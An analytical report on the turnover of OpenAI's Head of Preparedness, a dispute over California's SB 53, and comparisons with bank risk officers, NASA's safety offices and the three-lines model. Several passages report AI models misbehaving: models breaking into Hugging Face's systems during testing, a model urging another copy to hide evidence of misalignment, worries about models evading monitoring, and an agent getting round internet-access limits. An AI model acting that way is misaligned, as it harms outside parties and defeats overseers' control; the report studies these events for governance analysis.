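Within a week of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its safety framework and therefore California's SB 53. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Fines could reach millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

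The Midas Project said a High cyber rating required safeguards against a model's own harmful actions before wide internal use, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the wording, which it admitted was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a High model could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident that it complied with the law.

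The Midas Project has the better case on the text. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the system card published with the model, although the law allowed it to amend the framework first. The factual part of its defence also has problems. OpenAI conceded in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model keep making progress over tens of hours of analysis. Human experts took part in that work, so the result does not prove autonomy, but it makes OpenAI's denial harder to accept.

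OpenAI had begun monitoring its staff's use of its models five months earlier, but only after the fact. It wrote in the card that this monitoring would not prevent harm well enough to support the kind of safeguards report that internal use would need. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, OpenAI had more or less acknowledged that it had not met those requirements.

The claim remains an allegation. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

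This episode is also the best evidence that leaving the post of Head of Preparedness empty mattered. OpenAI wrote in February that it had "recently realized" the wording was unclear, ten months after publishing it. For nearly all of that time, it had no named Head of Preparedness. A head responsible for refining the framework might have caught the problem before a model made it urgent, although the Safety Advisory Group, which oversaw the framework throughout, evidently did not.

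### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. The incident shows that tests for dangerous abilities need their own safeguards. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and most of OpenAI's published safeguards are meant to stop customers. Because the rating that would justify stronger protection comes only after the test, containment has to match what the model might be able to do, with a margin for error. A longer test is not always safer, because every extra week under weak containment adds exposure.

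METR, an outside tester, had raised a related problem about two weeks earlier in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved (METR, 2026). It credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring internal use and sharing what it found. The incidents OpenAI had reported included a model's attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned that it might worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, because they could have learned to evade the monitoring. It thought conventional pre-release tests could not settle this question, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

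Critics argued that the models had already reached Critical, which should have halted their development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes three of them: Calvin, the Midas Project's founder Tyler Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. Johnston also gave the best counterargument, that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the incident had demonstrated the most severe kind.

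OpenAI did not say whether it considered the models Critical. It told Nolan that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of the board's safety committee, and would publish a technical report, which it did in August. Johnston also pointed out that the models had clearly shown long-range autonomy, although OpenAI had relied on its absence in February. He asked where the safeguards were, since by OpenAI's own reading of its framework they should already have been in place.

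### Astra, the pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI disclosed more about its next model, Astra. It warned about the model on 7 August, rated it Critical on 1 September and began rolling it out to a limited group of organisations two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Between the warning and the rating, OpenAI paused some of its training. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The framework called for roughly this, although two weeks is not long to work out safeguards for a level that OpenAI had left unspecified since April 2025. The pause also came several weeks later than critics said it should have.

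A second pause followed in September. OpenAI said it would stop other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the decision to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got round limits on its internet access. The Associated Press (2026) instead links it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. By including evaluation in the pause, OpenAI was now treating its own tests as a source of risk, which it had not done widely enough before July.

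In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). If the report is accurate, this is the clearest case in the period of test results stopping a product, and it happened while OpenAI had no Head of Preparedness.

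That counts against the idea that only a dedicated head could get a release stopped. But OpenAI made these decisions after its agents had attacked another company, while politicians and the press were watching, and any executive would have found it hard to approve a release despite a bad test result. GPT-4o is a better test of ordinary conditions, when nothing had gone wrong and a rival was about to launch. TNW's test was whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself. Its record on that is mixed, since it disclosed the September pause, but the public learned from a newspaper that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

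### Why the table cannot isolate the effect of leadership

OpenAI's ratings rose from Medium to Critical in a little over two years, mainly because each model could do more than the last. A team that kept the same standards throughout would have produced a similar rise, and a team whose standards had slipped a little might have too.

The rules also changed in April 2025, a few weeks after Quiñonero Candela's departure. The first framework barred the release of any model still rated High after mitigation. The second removed that bar, so "High and released" was impossible under Madry and became routine under his successors. OpenAI also stopped rating persuasion, so a dispute like the one about GPT-4o could not happen under the second framework, and the absence of such disputes from the later rows is not evidence about the quality of the testing.

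OpenAI changed some of its tests but kept their names. It introduced its simulated networks in April 2025, added scenarios with later releases, and replaced its set of hacking challenges that July because some had become trivial. These changes improved the tests, and OpenAI made several of them with no named head. Because of the changes, a fail in 2025 followed by a pass in 2026 does not measure progress on a fixed scale.

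Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself or from people with reasons to speak against it. The company writes the system cards, chooses what to report from its own tests and has sometimes approved what outsiders publish. The accounts of rushed testing come largely from anonymous staff, whose willingness to talk to reporters varies with morale. There are detailed descriptions of nine bad days in May 2024 and nothing comparable for any release in the second half of 2025. That could mean that testing had improved, or that the people who would have complained had left. (Kahn and colleagues reported that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned in the six months to October 2024.)

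Altman was chief executive under every arrangement in the table, and he or his designate had the final say on releases. Comparing the arrangements can therefore only show the effect of the people below him, who supplied the evidence and advice.

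## Explanations for the turnover and evidence from other industries

None of the three people OpenAI has named as Head of Preparedness held the post for nine full months. The table covers the period from the team's announcement in October 2023 to the reorganisation at the end of July 2026. The 18 July 2024 date for Madry's move is accurate to within two days.

| In charge | From | To | Days | Months |
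|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | 26 October 2023 | 18 July 2024 | 266 | 8.7 |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 18 July 2024 | 24 March 2025 | 249 | 8.2 |
| No named head | 24 March 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 316 | 10.4 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 178 | 5.8 |

The team had no publicly named head for 31% of the whole 1,009-day period. Counting only from Madry's move, the share is 43%. If August to mid-November 2026 also counts as a vacancy, the share since October 2023 is 38%.

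The least certain date is the end of Quiñonero Candela's tenure. He was already winding down at the end of 2024. If he had stopped by then, the gap lasted 13 months, or 40% of the period. If he stayed until mid-April 2025, as his career profile suggests, it lasted 29% of the period.

The three Heads of Preparedness lasted 231 days on average. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. The average tenure therefore covered about two release cycles, which is short for a job where the lessons of one release should improve the tests for the next.

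### How fast the rest of OpenAI changed

Many other senior people also left OpenAI. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer since 2022, announced on 25 September 2024 that she was leaving, as did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research. In 2025 the heads of personnel and communications left, and Meta hired at least seven of OpenAI's researchers, according to TNW. Denise Dresser announced in August 2026 that she was leaving as chief revenue officer after eight months, about as long as Quiñonero Candela ran Preparedness.

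The posts closest to Preparedness changed hands less often. Heidecke ran Safety Systems for about 20 months. Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist in May 2024 and was still at OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI also filled these posts faster when they became vacant. Altman put Mark Chen in charge of research on the day McGrew resigned, though nobody took Murati's title that day, and Chen named Saachi Jain as the interim head in his memo about Heidecke's exit. OpenAI took almost nine months to advertise the Preparedness post.

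Murati, McGrew and Zoph also left the company, whereas Madry, Quiñonero Candela and Scandinaro stopped leading Preparedness but stayed. Figures for executive departures are therefore a poor measure of turnover at the top of Preparedness, because none of its three heads would have counted as a departure when he left the role.

The best-known number for safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained that August. Goldman names ten who had gone, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. With Kokotajlo himself, that accounts for 11 of the 14, assuming he counted them all, so the estimate is probably about right. (Kahn and colleagues' later figure, that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned in six months,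 may well rest on the same estimate, since Goldman co-wrote that story.)

It is less clear what the estimate measures. Kokotajlo decided who counted as working on AGI safety, and he had left the company four months earlier. He also said that other employees worked on the safety of current models, and that some former Superalignment members had continued similar projects on other teams. There is no matching figure for product engineers over the same months, so nobody can say how far the 47% loss exceeded normal turnover. A loss that size would be very high at most companies, but OpenAI had recently fired and reinstated its chief executive.

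Goldman also cites researchers who would not have regretted the loss, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought AGI was decades away and fears about it overhyped. Their objection doesn't help explain why people left. It is also a weaker argument against having a Preparedness team, which tested models OpenAI was about to sell.

### Four explanations

Former staff, OpenAI and outside observers have offered four explanations for the turnover. The table compares the explanations' differing predictions with four events.

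| Explanation | Heads left the post but stayed at OpenAI | Post empty for ten months | Post refilled in February 2026, then gone by August | OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pressure pushed risk work aside | Fits either way | Expected | Refilling it is a surprise | Expected |
| OpenAI folded safety into development | Expected | Expected | Refilling it is a surprise | Expected for Superalignment, less so for policy work |
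| The whole company turns over fast | A surprise | A surprise, since other posts filled quickly | Fits either way | A surprise |
| Individuals had their own reasons | Expected | A surprise | Expected only if Scandinaro asked to move | A surprise |

Kokotajlo's version of the first explanation is the most useful because it could hold even if no executive ordered the safety staff out or decided to neglect the Preparedness team. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI shifted towards products. He described a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. He also thought that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and what they gain by thinking it.

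This is the best explanation for the length of the 2025 vacancy, since OpenAI left the post empty for months after Heidecke's June warning about biology. It fits less well with the High ratings OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 during the vacancy. None of the three heads has publicly complained of pressure either, though all three stayed at the company and had reason to be tactful.

OpenAI's explanation is that it was moving safety work closer to the people who build the models. Altman spoke of unifying safety work in 2024, a spokesperson described preparedness work spread over several teams in 2025, and Chen merged safety with research in 2026. This does not easily explain why OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for one directly responsible leader. OpenAI had little reason to bring the post back if spreading the work out had gone well, and little reason to spread it out again within six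 months of Scandinaro's appointment if it had gone badly. A steady policy could not account for the reversal, but new managers with different views or the Hugging Face attack could.

The third explanation, that everyone at OpenAI moves on quickly, fits the departures of Weng, Schulman and Heidecke reasonably well, but it explains turnover in the Preparedness post poorly, for the reasons already given.

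Personal reasons are best documented for Quiñonero Candela, who asked to go back to building things. Brundage also explained his exit in detail, and Madry later described being drawn to product work. But a person's reasons for leaving can't explain why a company doesn't replace him. They are also partly tied to the job. The Head of Preparedness had to work largely by persuading other people, and researchers who prefer to build things, like Quiñonero Candela, might well tire of that quickly.

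The changes most plausibly had different causes. Quiñonero Candela appears to have left by choice, and the post then stayed empty because no one with the power to fill it considered it urgent. The July 2026 change was a management decision, and OpenAI's explanation fits it best. Madry's move in 2024 could have been either a promotion or a removal.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its rules for dangerous capabilities. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post for about a year from the autumn of 2023. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024 and still held it in the spring of 2025. The post changed hands once in that time, with no gap, so its leadership was more stable than OpenAI's.

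The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also gave the officer a formal role, alongside the chief executive, in deciding whether safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness never had such a role. But Anthropic kept the position stable by giving it to founders who already had other senior jobs. Kaplan was responsible for the science behind the models he was supposed to restrain, whereas a bank would not normally let its head of trading also serve as chief risk officer.

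Google DeepMind is harder to compare. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the company's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding its AI ethics principles, and a council has no single tenure to measure.

### What happened when banks hired risk officers

Banks offer the best statistics on whether a separate risk team reduces risk. A trader can make a bet that earns a little in most years and loses a fortune in a rare bad one, and collect bonuses until then. Regulators and investors can't easily tell such bets from skill. One remedy is a risk team with enough power to block them.

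Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether such teams work. They took the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they read the banks' filings and built a risk management index. The index, as set out in the working-paper version by Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), rises if:

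- the bank has a chief risk officer;
- that officer is among the five best-paid executives, and earns a large amount relative to the chief executive;
- the directors on the board's risk committee have banking experience, and the committee meets often.

So the index measures how much power the risk officer has, as well as whether there is one.

Their main measure of danger is tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Within the same bank, from 1995 to 2010, tail risk was also lower after a year with a stronger risk function. In the 2010 version, which used a slightly different sample, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a large fall in tail risk, of 0.62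 standard deviations.

A cautious bank might hire a strong risk officer and also take fewer risks, without the officer causing the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli think this happens and is very hard to separate from a real effect, but their statistical tests suggest it doesn't fully explain the link between strong risk officers and lower risk. Another of their findings, however, suggests that culture matters a lot. Banks that suffered most in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade than other banks and did not strengthen them any faster.

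*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses a cleaner test for cause. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already complied and others had to change. The study compares these two groups before and after the requirements, and also compares banks just above each threshold with banks just below it, using a sample of 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

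Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and in one comparison there was weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons.

The two results are compatible. Under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, so their finding is about how strong the risk function was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether the post existed. The latter suggest that banks may have treated the rule as a nuisance, or that the new officers weren't qualified to catch serious problems. Their findings apply mainly to banks near the two thresholds, and they could not check whether each officer really reported to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the law required.

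Earlier research found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to use more derivatives. Researchers called this moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. Altman's remark that he would sleep better after hiring Scandinaro was probably just a compliment, but a chief executive who feels reassured by a hire may also monitor risks less closely.

These studies suggest that, at OpenAI, the authority of the Head of Preparedness matters more than whether the post was filled. The head's base salary was not far above a researcher's, so the head was very unlikely to be one of the company's five best-paid people. The head also had no guaranteed line to the board after April 2025. The post would probably score low on Ellul and Yerramilli's index even when filled, which may partly explain why the testing looks much the same with and without a named head.

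### NASA's safety offices

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam had struck its wing at launch. In a chapter of its *Report Volume I* (2003) on the organisation behind the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that investigators too often find the broken part and the person closest to it, replace both, and wrongly think they have solved the problem. The board wrote that an organisation's culture "can persist through reorganizations and the reassignment of key personnel".

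NASA had been told repeatedly that its safety offices were not independent enough. After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, Congress made it set up separate safety offices, but their funding was tied to the programmes they were supposed to oversee. After the Challenger explosion in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes. NASA created the office at its headquarters without giving it that authority, and safety work elsewhere in the agency still depended on other programmes for funding. A government audit in 1990 found that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. A review in 1999 reached much the same conclusion and warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk.

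In 2002 a task force proposed requiring three approvals, or "keys", for each shuttle launch, one of them held by an independent safety function. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not consider this a perfect solution, but it wanted an independent body with the authority to halt launch preparations. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by Warwick of FlightGlobal).

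In the most uncomfortable parallel for OpenAI, NASA officials believed, and told the investigators, that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board found that this was not true in practice, and that safety staff had often accepted serious risks without analysis to justify them. OpenAI also invites every employee to report a suspected breach of its framework. This policy is useful, but it depends on employees being willing to delay a launch that their managers want.

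NASA's safety offices, however, failed because they lacked money and authority, not because of turnover. They had staff and titles throughout 17 years of warnings. This agrees with the second bank study and suggests that a stable Preparedness team without power would have been only a partial improvement.

### Three lines of defence

Companies in finance and other industries often divide risk management into three "lines". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could do the same. The first line builds and sells the product and manages its risks. The second gives the first expert help, and monitors and challenges it. The third is internal audit, a team outside management that reports to the board on how well the other two are working.

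Preparedness was closest to a second line because it tested models that others had built, but it also helped to design safeguards, which is first-line work. Since OpenAI put its safety teams under research in July 2026, its second line has been part of its first. Schuett lists this closeness among the known failures of the three-lines model, because risk staff who work too closely with the people responsible for profit tend to adopt their appetite for risk. Another known failure is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it.

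OpenAI does not appear to have had a third line. In his 2023 paper, which he revised after the Preparedness Framework came out, Schuett found no sign that the leading AI developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. In May 2024, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee, which partly filled the role of a risk committee. Schuett calls internal audit the board's "eyes and ears". An internal auditor tells the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

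Such an auditor would have had plenty to do at OpenAI. In 2025 and 2026 it could have told the directors that:

- nobody was named as responsible for the evidence on a model as a whole;
- the new framework had dropped their monthly report;
- the wording on safeguards for High cyber models was unclear.

None of this requires rare machine learning skills. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of a company's governance as cheaper, less disruptive to releases and slower to go out of date than audits of models or the systems around them. In late 2025, they found little evidence that anyone was providing this kind of assurance at the leading developers, who mostly paid outsiders to test particular models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are now asked to decide who will assess their risk management and report to the board, but they can choose the structure. OpenAI's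 planned share listing may also encourage this kind of assurance, since internal audit is standard in listed companies. Schuett warns that the big technology firms that already have internal audit teams often neglect the risks AI poses to society.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that managers find informal ways to influence it, and that it depends on the few people who understand both auditing and AI. He also could not find good studies showing that the three-lines model works. In one survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, but this is weak evidence that the model works. Studies of internal audit alone are more encouraging, though one of those he cites surveyed only 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany and measured how managers perceived risk.

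### Where the comparisons break down

The comparison with banks holds best for incentives. In both industries, the people who take risks benefit quickly, the harm is rare and may come later, and part-time directors depend on executives for information. The bank studies also show that an organisation chart doesn't always include what matters in a risk function.

The comparison with banks fails because the risks of AI are much harder to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare banks' risk-management structures because share prices show when each bank did badly. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and six or seven companies with a few years of history are too few for the same test. Bank risk officers also have decades of data on how loans go bad, while a Preparedness lead has to guess what a model could do before anyone has seen it do it.

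A bank that avoids a disaster protects its own shareholders, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that strong risk functions were associated with higher profits. But much of the harm from an OpenAI model that helped someone make a pathogen would fall on people with no stake in the company. OpenAI therefore has less reason than a bank to build a strong risk function on its own, which strengthens the case for making one independent and having outsiders check it.

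NASA is a closer comparison in some ways, because it also dealt with new technology under schedule pressure. But foam had struck shuttles many times before the 2003 Columbia accident, and that information was available to anyone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI's harder problem may be failures that nobody has seen yet, and even an independent office with the power to stop a release can't act on a danger it hasn't found.

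### The strongest case for embedded safety staff

That last point is the best argument for putting safety staff among the people who build the models. Someone has to find the danger first, and the people who watch a model train every day are the most likely to notice that it has learned something unexpected. Gomez and colleagues note that model audits go out of date fast, need scarce experts and close access to training, and may not be feasible for models that change quickly before release.

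NASA's history supports this. After Challenger, the agency concentrated on an independent safety office at headquarters. The Columbia investigators expected to find safety staff deeply engaged at every level of shuttle management, but found them missing from important discussions. During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers with the right expertise studied the foam strike, but its charter was vague and it had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The investigators called this lack of connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication. Taking part in the managers' meetings would have helped that team more than independence.

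Embedded researchers also improve the product. Goldman points out that some of the best methods for keeping today's chatbots from writing malware or giving weapons advice came from people working on the safety of future AGI. Those methods might have taken much longer to reach a model if the researchers had worked in a separate office, writing assessments.

The argument is a good reason to embed most of the staff in research, but a much weaker reason to have no one outside it. Embedded staff are good at finding problems but badly placed to insist on them when their own managers want to ship. The three-lines model allows for both embedded and outside staff, and the Columbia investigators also thought that organisations that handle dangerous technology well can work in a centralised or decentralised way as the situation requires. OpenAI could leave its cyber, biology and self-improvement leads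 where they are and have a small team outside research check their evidence. That team would report to the board's safety committee and have the authority to delay a release. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November do some of this checking but can't delay a release.
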